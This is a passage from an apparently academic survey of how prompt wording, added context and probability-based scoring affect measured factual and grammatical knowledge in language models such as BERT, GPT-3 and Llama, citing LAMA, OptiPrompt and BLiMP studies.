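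Jiang and colleagues also reported a measure that exposes this by calculating accuracy separately for each answer and then averaging the results. Prompt A gets 100% for Antarctica and zero for the other four continents, so it averages 20%, while prompt B still gets 50%. On T-REx, a rule that always gives the most common answer drops from 22.0% on the usual measure to 2.2% on this one. BERT-base's best single prompt scores 22.8%, the same as the handwritten prompts, so its three-point gain disappears. The best weighted combination scores 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5.

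AutoPrompt produced a real case of prompt A. For the relation "position held", it found "[subject] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", which made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test. This prompt scored about 27% because that share of the subjects were bishops, while the handwritten prompt scored 8%. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and the training answers from the trigger tokens, but "consecrated" is neither. They acknowledge that their prompts often just make the most common answer more probable. Ordinary English can have the same effect. BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of subjects with "has the position of ___" and for 50.9% with "has the position of a ___".

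To find out how many test facts the training facts give away, Zhong and colleagues made predictions without using a trained language model. Always giving the commonest training answer scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words *w* in the subject's name, scored 24.6%:

$$P(o \mid s) \propto P(o)\prod_{i} P(o \mid w_i)$$

It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

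They then ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT-base with random weights. Such a network has not been trained on any text and encodes no facts, but it scored about 20% with optimised prompts. This is the most direct objection to treating the score of an optimised prompt as a lower bound on what a model knows. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but its score is not necessarily a lower bound either, because on the trained BERT its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations.

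Finally, Zhong and colleagues divided the test into easy facts and the rest. They called a fact easy if the Naive Bayes classifier could predict it, or if BERT could after starting with random weights or random embeddings and training on the same facts. The table gives BERT-base's scores on the two parts.

| Prompts | 10,546 easy facts (%) | 23,493 other facts (%) | All 34,039 facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
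| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Handwritten or paraphrased, best one per relation | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

On the harder facts, AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts shrinks from 11 points to 2.4, and OptiPrompt's shrinks from 17.5 to 8.7. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point lead is the better estimate of what the handwritten prompts had missed, but it could be too high, because Zhong and colleagues point out that subtler patterns might give away some of the harder facts too. It could also be too low, because it leaves out easy facts that a model may well encode, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne.

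Results differ greatly between relations. In the work of Jiang and colleagues, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised the score for one relation from 0.5% to 23.7%, which looked like one of their most impressive gains. But on the harder facts for that relation, the score rose only from zero to 0.2%. Nearly all the gain came from facts that a good guesser could get, and "midfielder" alone is the answer to 42% of the questions.

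Citizenship is a much better example for critics of word-prediction probes. BERT scored 0.0% with the handwritten prompt, "[subject] is ___ citizen". The expected answers are names of countries, but only an adjective fits the grammar. For Jens Evensen, who was Norwegian, BERT predicted "Danish". With "[subject] is a citizen of ___", it scored 41.5%, and 31.9% on the harder facts. Always guessing the most common answer would score only about 10%, so such guessing cannot explain the rise. A test that used only the original prompt would have found no knowledge of citizenship in BERT.

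Searching for a better prompt did not always help. On places of birth, the plain prompt "was born in" scored 21.1%, compared with 19.5% for AutoPrompt and 20.6% for OptiPrompt. On capitals, the handwritten prompts scored higher than every kind of optimised prompt. Both relations already had natural wording, and neither had a dominant answer that a search could exploit.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) drew the harsher conclusion that LAMA scores mainly measure how well a prompt happens to fit the test's answers. They built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. With the handwritten prompts, BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five most common answers for each relation covered 7.8% of the new facts on average, but BERT still gave one of its own five most common predictions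 for 52.2% of them. Its predictions also followed a similar distribution when the researchers hid the subject and asked only "___ was born in ___", with a correlation above 0.6 between the two distributions in more than half of the relations.

Some of the higher-scoring prompts describe a different relation from the one being tested. In the test of where a person worked, "was born in ___" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in ___" scored 11.0%.

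The bias is real, but these results don't show that BERT was only guessing. On the balanced test, always giving the most common answer would score 1.7%, so BERT's 16.5% is about ten times what it could score by ignoring the subject. Names that reveal the answer must account for some of that difference, and knowledge probably accounts for some of the rest. The balanced test also has a larger share of rare answers, which a model is less likely to have learned, so part of the drop in score may come from harder facts rather than fewer lucky guesses.

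### Whether paraphrases get the same answer

Researchers can also vary the wording without looking for the best prompt. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, assembled 328 prompts for 38 relations, about nine per relation, and had experts check that the prompts for each relation were paraphrases of each other. They restricted models to the possible answers for each relation, which ruled out words that merely fit the grammar.

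For relations with one right answer per subject, BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases 61.1% of the time. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar". It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. The share of facts it can be credited with knowing therefore depends on how strictly one defines knowing.

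Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. A rule that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time, and BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. However, BERT-large was more consistent about facts it got right with at least one wording (65.2%) than about facts it never got right (48.1%).

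Extra training can make recall less dependent on wording. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching predictions for paraphrases of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right with every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%, while its score on the original wording rose only from 45.6% to 47.4%. The training did not cover the facts in those 25 relations, so the gains more likely came from better recall than from new knowledge.

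### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Chat models, unlike BERT, can follow instructions, but whether they are less sensitive to wording depends on what is measured. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase benchmark questions, discarded versions that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with random sampling turned off. They graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

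Rewording the prompt barely changed average scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. But its grade varied across wordings on 29.7% of the questions. In the average, gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Some of these changes do not concern knowledge. The grades of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, changed on 47% of the SimpleQA questions, but only about 1% of its answers were correct. Most of its changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

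In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models with 12 templates that changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When they had the model write an answer and another model judge it, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Rigid scoring could also have exaggerated the sensitivity in the earlier LAMA results, because LAMA gives no credit for a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "Norwegian" for "Norway".

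They also had people grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, and 88% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates. Much of that agreement is probably on questions the model always gets wrong, since it gets only about 16% of SimpleQA right, according to Faghih and colleagues. Grades varied on the other six questions, which is a large share given that one would expect the model to answer only about eight of the 50 correctly. Faghih and colleagues found that grades varied on 18% of questions for the same model, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

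Other recent studies also find that models' answers can change when a question is reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of benchmark questions when the questions were paraphrased. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger size, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity. They measured sensitivity by changes in how parts of the prompt combine to produce the output score, not by changes in accuracy.

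*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found the opposite trend on a different task, in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Across five phrasings, the share of answers that GPT-2 models gave from memory varied by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the share for newer models varied much more. Newer models may rely more on the prompt, which would make their answers vary less with phrasing on a plain question but more when the prompt includes a false answer.

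Elazar and colleagues' finding still holds for models as recent as GPT-4.1 (2025), so a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence about whether the model knows that fact. But rewording no longer produces large jumps in total scores. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, averaging over paraphrases usually changed a model's accuracy by less than five points, so a single sensible wording now gives a fair estimate of how often a model answers correctly. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt are harder to apply to the leading commercial models because both need gradients, which outside researchers cannot get from models they can access only through the developer's servers.

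Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover missed answers by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% correct to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers, which suggests slightly better recall. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the main change was more guessing. GPT-4o did worse when it paraphrased the questions first.

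### What remains unfound

If a model fails with one wording and succeeds with another, and the success was not a guess, then the failure depended on the wording. It is much harder to tell how many facts a model knows that no wording has yet brought out. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large missed a third of facts with every paraphrase, and took this as evidence that it does not store much of T-REx. They may be right, but their evidence rests on about nine attempts per fact. Jiang and colleagues used up to 40 mined prompts per relation, plus the handwritten one. At least one of these prompts got the right answer from BERT-base for 52.6% of facts, compared with 39.6% for the best combination of prompts. Adding more prompts could raise the 52.6% but not lower it, and the method gives no way to tell when enough have been tried.

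More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. If a model that does not know a fact has a chance *g* of guessing it with each wording, and the guesses are independent, its chance of being right at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-g)^n$$

If a model's chance *g* of guessing correctly is 5% for each wording and its guesses are independent, it will answer 37% of the questions it doesn't know correctly with at least one of nine wordings. Guesses on paraphrases are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every wording that researchers add. Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions that a model gets right with at least one wording as an approximate upper bound on its knowledge. That share includes correct guesses and misses facts that the model would recall only with a wording nobody tried, so strictly it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

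## Adding sentences before the blank

Researchers can also keep the tested sentence unchanged and add text before it. "Everyone knows that" was a minimal case, because those three words carry no information about the subject. Longer additions usually do, and they can raise a score in two ways. The added text may provide cues that help the model recall a fact its weights already encode, or it may supply the answer, in which case a model without the fact would do just as well. Only the first effect supports the critics of word-prediction probes, because it shows that the bare prompt missed some knowledge.

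Added sentences differ in how much of the answer they reveal. "Jobs was from California" gives away the answer to "Steve Jobs was born in ___". A sentence about Apple would mostly help a model that already connects Jobs with California, but it would also narrow the guesses of a model that does not.

### Text about the subject

In a follow-up to LAMA, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, gave BERT-large four kinds of extra text:

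- **Relevant text** was the Wikipedia snippet that LAMA stores with each fact, cut to five sentences.
- **Retrieved text** was the first paragraph that a search system found for the question.
- **Generated text** was five sentences by a left-to-right model with 1.4 billion parameters, which continued from the question.
- **Misleading text** was the relevant snippet for a different fact with the same relation and another answer.

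They placed the text after the question, where a masked model can still use it. The table shows the scores on LAMA without ConceptNet, and the percentage of all T-REx questions for which the text made the prediction better or worse.

| Added text | Score (%) | Answer in text: better / worse | Answer not in text: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | – | – |
| Misleading | 30.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 3.1 |
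| Generated | 29.0 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 6.2 |
| Retrieved | 42.8 | 14.0 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 3.9 |
| Relevant | 63.6 | 32.6 / 3.5 | 1.4 / 0.1 |

Most of the large gains came from added sentences that contained the answer. BERT-large got 1.4% of birth dates right without help and 98.1% with the relevant snippet, but it found the dates in the snippet, so the gain does not show that it already knew them. Retrieved text also helped mainly when it contained the answer. When it did not, slightly more predictions became wrong than were corrected.

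Cao and colleagues got a similar result with the same search method. The answer appeared in 45.3% of the retrieved paragraphs. On questions where it did, adding the paragraph raised BERT-large's accuracy from 34.8% to 64.1%. On the rest, accuracy fell from 25.4% to 23.3%.

In the 3.2% of predictions that improved even though the added text didn't contain the answer, the text might still have reminded BERT of it, but two of Petroni and colleagues' examples suggest another explanation. For "Allan Sandage works in the field of ___", BERT-large's top prediction was "engineering". When a paragraph about variable stars in another galaxy came first, the model gave "astronomy" a probability of almost 100%. The paragraph may have helped BERT recall that Sandage was an astronomer, but BERT might have predicted "astronomy" for any name after such a paragraph.

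The other example is about the position Giacomo Tedesco plays. BERT-large first predicted "center", then "midfielder" once the prompt included a sentence identifying him and his brothers as football players. Since "midfielder" is such a common answer in LAMA, the fact that Tedesco plays football would be enough for a good guess.

### Hiding the answer

The retrieved paragraphs raised the overall score from 30.4% to 41.4%. To see how much of this gain depended on the answer appearing in the paragraphs, Cao and colleagues hid it wherever it occurred. The score was then 35.7%, so about half of the gain remained.

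They then checked whether BERT could restore the hidden answer from the rest of the paragraph. It could for 60% of the questions, and on those the paragraph raised accuracy by 21.2 points, compared with only 7.0 points on the rest. Cao and colleagues call it "implicit leakage" when the answer can be restored this way, and they conclude that added text helps because it states or implies the answer.

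That conclusion may be too strong, because the paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's training text. BERT may restore an answer because the surrounding words reveal it, or because it learned the fact in training and the paragraph is a better prompt than LAMA's template. The restoration test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 7.0-point gain is safer evidence of reminding, but it applies to only about 18% of all questions (40% of 45.3%), so it adds about 1.3 points to the overall score. Relevant snippets without the answer had a similar effect, improving 1.4% of T-REx predictions and worsening 0.1%. Even these small gains may come partly from the kind of narrowing that probably helped with Tedesco.

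### Example sentences about other subjects

Added text can also show a model what sort of answer the researcher wants. *How to Query Language Models?* describes a test that placed ten completed sentences about other subjects before the question, all built from the same template as the question. When the researchers picked subjects similar to the one in the question, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. They took this as a sign that language models contain more knowledge than people had assumed.

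One of their examples is Rodmarton, a village in England. BERT-large completed "Rodmarton is a ___" with "farmer" (3.9%) and "businessman" (2.5%). When the prompt first stated that a certain airport is an airport, the model's top two answers were "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). When the added sentence was "Nantmor is a village", the model gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. The airport sentence provides better evidence because, unlike the Nantmor sentence, it does not contain the answer.

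Cao and colleagues removed this problem by choosing ten random examples that never included the right answer. BERT-large's score still rose, from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then ranked the right answer only among words of the right type, such as cities for a question about a city. The examples raised that rank for 33.1% of questions and lowered it for 31.5%, which is close to what chance would produce. So the examples helped BERT give the right type of answer but didn't help it choose between answers of that type.

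Cao and colleagues count this against BERT as a source of facts, but it supports part of the critics' case. If BERT already ranks the right country above all other countries, but a prompt without examples leads it to predict some other kind of word, it scores zero on a fact it can pick out. In that case, the examples clarify the question without supplying the answer. The largest gain, 43.4 points, was on citizenship, the relation with the faulty template.

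Newer models can misread a prompt in the same way. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of ___" were words like "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian was added before the prompt, the top completions were "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, so the link between Argentina and Spanish must have come from the model.

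Examples do not always help. On Google-RE, ten similar examples lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5% to 7.0%. *How to Query Language Models?* suggests that BERT had been guessing places of birth and death from the sound of people's names, and that the examples interfered with this.

### Misleading words and negation

In the experiment by Petroni and colleagues, misleading text lowered BERT-large's score by only half a point. This small drop depended on a separator token and on markers that label the question and the added text as two segments. When the researchers joined the two into one segment, misleading text lowered the score by 12.4 points, about 40% of BERT-large's score without the added text.

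They trace this to the second task in BERT's training, predicting whether one passage follows another in a real document. BERT classified only 14.0% of the misleading T-REx texts as continuations of the question, compared with 89.7% of the retrieved ones. They suggest that BERT learned to ignore a second segment that seems unrelated to the first. RoBERTa, which was not trained on this task, was more vulnerable to misleading text and benefited less from a separator. That fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways.

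A single word can be enough to mislead BERT. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took facts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer with a question mark in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT-large now answered "talk". They tried four versions:

- **Random:** an arbitrary word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___".
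- **Same relation:** the right answer for some other subject, such as "Somalia?"
- **Near miss:** a wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly, such as "Prussia?"
- **Distant near miss:** the same word, but with 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" before the question.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT-large lost.

| Facts | Random | Same relation | Near miss | Distant near miss |
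|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

This design can only reveal harm, because the model gets every fact right at the start. The random words show how much damage comes from adding any word. On many-to-one facts, near misses do about 38 points more damage than random words.

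Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT mostly matches patterns and recalls few learned facts. Their results also fit the milder reading that BERT encodes many of the facts but a nearby word can outweigh them. For "Cicero? Platonism is named after ___", BERT still ranked "Plato" second. BERT lost nearly all of its correct answers about birthplaces but fewer than a third of those about one-to-one facts, such as capitals, which is what one would expect if many of the birthplace answers had been guesses based on names.

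They also tested negation by inserting "not" or a similar word into the sentence. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can ___" and about 74% in "Birds cannot ___". On many-to-one facts, its first choice was the same with and without the negation in 45.0% of cases. A correct "fly" in the ordinary test may therefore reflect only that "birds" and "fly" often occur together.

Negated prompts are a hard test of knowledge, though, because people rarely write down what is not the case, many words would make the sentence true, and a masked model has to predict some word even if none is clearly more likely than the rest. BERT's predictions were still sometimes reasonable. For sentences like "The capital of X is not ___", they included "listed" and "known" near the top, which are natural continuations.

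### Related words

A related word need not be a wrong answer. Psychologists have long known that people respond faster to "pilot" after seeing "airplane" than after seeing "table", an effect called semantic priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, looked for the same effect in BERT. They took 2,112 sets of a target word, a related word and an unrelated word from experiments with people. They placed one of the two words before a sentence with the target missing, such as "I want to become a ___", and measured the benefit of the related word in bits:

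$$F = \log_2 P(\text{target} \mid \text{related word}, C) - \log_2 P(\text{target} \mid \text{unrelated word}, C)$$

Here *C* is the sentence. A value of 1 means the related word makes the target twice as probable as the unrelated word does.

They tested each target in a neutral sentence and in ten others that ranged from loosely to tightly constrained. They measured constraint as the probability of the most likely completion, averaged over BERT-base and BERT-large. Related words helped most in loose sentences and less as constraint increased. In tight sentences, related words often made the target less likely than unrelated words did. For a young artist who "spent many hours a day ___", BERT-large gave "painting" a probability of 79% after "champagne" but 10% after "drawing", so *F* is about −3. After "drawing", it gave "drawing" itself 88%. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast",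 "bacon" had a probability of 78% after "meteorite" but dropped out of the top five after "pork", even though "pork" would be an odd completion there.

The benefit shrinks partly because a word that already has a probability of 89% can gain at most 0.17 bits. But that limit cannot explain why probabilities fell. With single-word primes, the related word raised the target's probability in BERT-base in fewer than half of the cases at the three highest of the ten levels of constraint.

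A good factual question is a tightly constrained sentence, so adding a related word to it is a poor way to elicit the fact from a model like BERT. Adding one is more promising when the prompt is vague, but the gain may then reflect only an association between two words, such as "airplane" and "pilot".

### Repetition in newer models

Niu and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models raise the probability of almost any word that has appeared in the prompt. They call this "contextual entrainment". It occurred even when the added text was one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, which can increase 10 to 100 times. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

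An added sentence can make a wrong word more probable without moving it above the right answer. When Niu and colleagues added a misleading sentence to questions about capitals, the misleading word's average rank rose from about 1,757th to about 38th, while the right answer stayed first. When they switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, the misleading word fell back to about 1,290th. Precision at one would not detect this effect, but the effect would distort a test based on answer probabilities.

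In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found contextual entrainment for whole sentences across 26 models. For example, a model gives "Paris is part of France" a higher probability as a reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?" if that sentence has just appeared in the prompt. This tendency was weaker in larger models, but the prompt had more effect on replies it did not contain.

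The effect of added sentences also depends on whether a model has been trained to follow instructions. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) compared seven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with eight instruction-tuned ones, all with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, each of 21 words was the target in four sentences that many other words could also complete, such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___" for "rash", with one to seven unrelated sentences between repetitions. By the fourth sentence, the target's log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models, but only by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned ones. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the word became roughly 8 to 62 times as probable in base models and 2 to 6 times as probable in instruction-tuned ones.

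The effect did not depend on the number of intervening sentences in base models, but it faded with distance in instruction-tuned models and in people. Among 38 volunteers, the share who produced the target word was 11.2% with no exposure and 41.7% after three exposures.

The repeated word in this experiment is the answer, so the experiment tests the effect of giving the model the answer. Another of Ren and Wang's experiments comes closer to separating that effect from the effect of context that doesn't contain the answer. Models classified nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving several times, with their earlier trials still in the prompt. In base models, repetition strongly favoured the correct label. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots but kept the nouns, only about 15% of the benefit remained. In instruction-tuned models, the average effect became negative. Most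 of the apparent benefit of seeing "tiger" earlier therefore came from seeing "living" next to it.

Ren and Wang use terms from human psychology to describe base models as automatic and instruction-tuned models as controlled. They acknowledge that instruction tuning may simply have taught models to avoid repetition. Either way, a priming result from a base model may not carry over to the chat model built on it.

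### Instructions that change what stands out

Added text can also shift a model's attention without adding any facts. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts as frames that make some parts of a task more salient. In one experiment, three small models labelled pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs stayed the same, but the instructions emphasised a different relation each time. Between 24% and 57% of pairs received more than one label from the same model.

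An instruction to look for contradictions could bring out an ability or merely make a model answer "contradiction" more often. The three labels were about equally common, so a third of the extra "contradiction" answers would be right by chance. A rough calculation from the published changes in recall and in the number of "contradiction" answers suggests that about 85% of the extra ones were right for Mistral-7B, 68% for Qwen3-4B and 39% for SmolLM2-1.7B. Mistral's overall accuracy also rose from 62.4% to 71.0%, so the instruction did bring out something that the neutral prompt had missed. For SmolLM2, it mostly just made "contradiction" a more frequent answer. However, these tasks test judgments about sentences in the prompt, not recall of stored facts.

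### Controls for reminding and telling

Safavi and Koutra ask which lexical cues a test of knowledge should allow. For sentences added before the blank, the answer depends on how well a model that hasn't learned the fact could fill in the blank using the same cues. Several controls help estimate this.

Removing the answer from the added text isn't enough, because the remaining words can still give it away. In the text about Tedesco, for example, a sentence can leave out "midfielder" and still rule out most other answers. A stricter test replaces the subject with an invented name in both the text and the question. If BERT still answers "astronomy" when the paragraph about variable stars accompanies a person who never existed, it is getting the answer from the paragraph.

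The comparison text should have the same length and format as the added text, since any addition can disturb a prediction. In the table above, BERT-large lost between 12% and 52% of its correct answers when Kassner and Schütze added random words, and joining two segments into one reduced accuracy more than the misleading content alone did. Misra and colleagues kept everything constant except one word. For longer passages, a researcher can use unrelated text of equal length as the comparison.

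These controls fit into one calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy for a real subject *s* or an invented one *s′*, with related text *r* that omits the answer or unrelated text *u* of the same length. An estimate of the gain from reminding is then

$$\big[A(s,r) - A(s,u)\big] - \big[A(s',r) - A(s',u)\big]$$

where the "right" answer for the invented subject is the one that belongs to the real subject it replaces. The first bracket contains everything that the related text contributes, and the second contains what it contributes without any knowledge of the subject. If related text raises accuracy by 12 points for real people and by 9 for invented ones, only 3 points are evidence of reminding. The invented names should resemble the real ones, because BERT can guess a birthplace from an Italian-sounding name.

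Text that a model writes for itself, including related facts it recalls while thinking, needs the same care. In the experiment by Petroni and colleagues, a different model wrote the generated text, so a correct answer in it could have been information that BERT lacked. Generated text without the answer worsened 6.2% of predictions and improved 2.5%, perhaps because BERT classified 97% of these texts as natural continuations of the question, whether or not they were true.

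## Asking a question versus reading the model's probabilities

Researchers can reword a prompt or add sentences to it, but they can also keep the test item the same and change what they measure. Instead of asking a model a question and scoring its reply, they can read the probabilities it gives to particular words or sentences. In studies of grammar, this has often revealed knowledge that asking missed. With facts, it is harder to tell whether the method reveals more knowledge, because a looser way of counting right answers also counts more guesses as correct.

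### Comparing the two sentences of a pair

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair: they differ in one element, and only one of them is grammatical. For a left-to-right model, the log-probability of a sentence *S* with tokens *w* is

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

and the model's preference for the first sentence over the second is

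$$\Delta = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The model passes if Δ is above zero. A Δ of 3, in natural logarithms, means that the model gives the grammatical sentence about 20 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. "Every child" adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference comes from the probability of "has" or "have" and the probability of "studied" after each.

Asking a model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" is a different task from reading its probabilities, because the model has to process the question, apply the idea of grammatical correctness to the quoted sentence and answer yes or no. Similarly, many people who would never say "every child have" could not explain what is wrong with it.

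The comparison has to stay within a pair because length and word choice also affect a sentence's probability, often more than grammar does. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that if two sentences convey exactly the same message and only one is grammatical, that one should be more probable. BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 67,000 pairs covering 67 grammatical contrasts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that spans 101 languages but tests only whether verbs agree with their subjects.

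### Four tasks, from word prediction to judgment

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ran both methods on the same items. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Each of the four tasks is further from plain word prediction than the one before it.

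| Task | Items | Reading probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences, 222 news openings | Probability of the real last word | The same, after a question about what comes next |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more probable | Which word is more likely to come next |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable | Whether each sentence is good English, yes or no |
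| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2 |

Even when Hu and Levy asked the model a question, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", rather than having it write a reply. Random sampling therefore could not affect the result.

The researchers used three prompts. The simplest put the question first and the test sentence last, so that the model predicted its answer close to the sentence. Another began with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and gave an instruction. The most complex put the sentence before the question, which left the sentence furthest from the answer.

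Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score, but the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when given the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did relatively well on the archer sentences with the complex question. Hu and Levy also correlated the strength of the preferences from the two methods. The correlation weakened as the task moved away from word prediction and as the prompt became less like a plain sentence. If asking a question simply revealed the model's word probabilities, neither change should have affected the correlation.

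The third task somewhat favors reading the probabilities, which only requires the grammatical sentence to be more probable than its partner. Asking requires "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the grammatical sentence and less probable for the other. A model that leans towards "Yes" for both will fail, even if it leans further for the grammatical one. The fourth task removes this disadvantage by showing both sentences at once. Every model that had been above chance improved, but reading the probabilities still generally did better.

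Hu and Levy conclude that a model may know a piece of grammar even if it fails to answer questions about it. They tried only three kinds of question and gave the models no worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap between asking a question and reading the probabilities.

### A dispute over the same 80 sentences

An exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) whether sentences were grammatically correct. The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight constructions, such as clauses nested inside other clauses and the order of adverbs. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

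The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. davinci3 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers between repetitions in about a fifth of cases. Taking each model's more frequent answer across repetitions did not help, because this raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones and gave more consistent answers.

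Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested davinci2 and davinci3 by reading the models' probabilities, and reported the results in a letter to the journal, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except the nested clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1%. The probabilities also tracked people's judgments of individual sentences. The higher a sentence's surprisal (a measure of its improbability under the model) relative to its partner's, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

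Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It labels "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that kind. Some of the other sentences labeled ungrammatical use "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held models and people to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. To test the models on single sentences too, Leivada and colleagues looked for one probability cut-off that would separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as poor as the models' answers in the original study.

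That result is weaker than it looks, because a probability cut-off would fail even for a model with perfect grammar. Suppose that each word in a text has a probability of about 1 in 20. Three extra words then make a sentence 8,000 times less probable, which outweighs a grammatical error that makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. A long, correct sentence will therefore often be less probable than a short, faulty one. The overlap that Leivada and colleagues found shows that raw probability doesn't measure grammaticality, but comparing sentences in pairs doesn't require it to.

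People can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a grammatical version of it, so a model that needs to compare the two differs from people in that respect. A model may also prefer "child has" to "child have" just because "child has" is more common, without applying a general rule. Near-perfect scores on these sentence pairs are therefore good evidence that the model's weights encode something that separates the sentences, but much weaker evidence that the model judges grammar as a person does.

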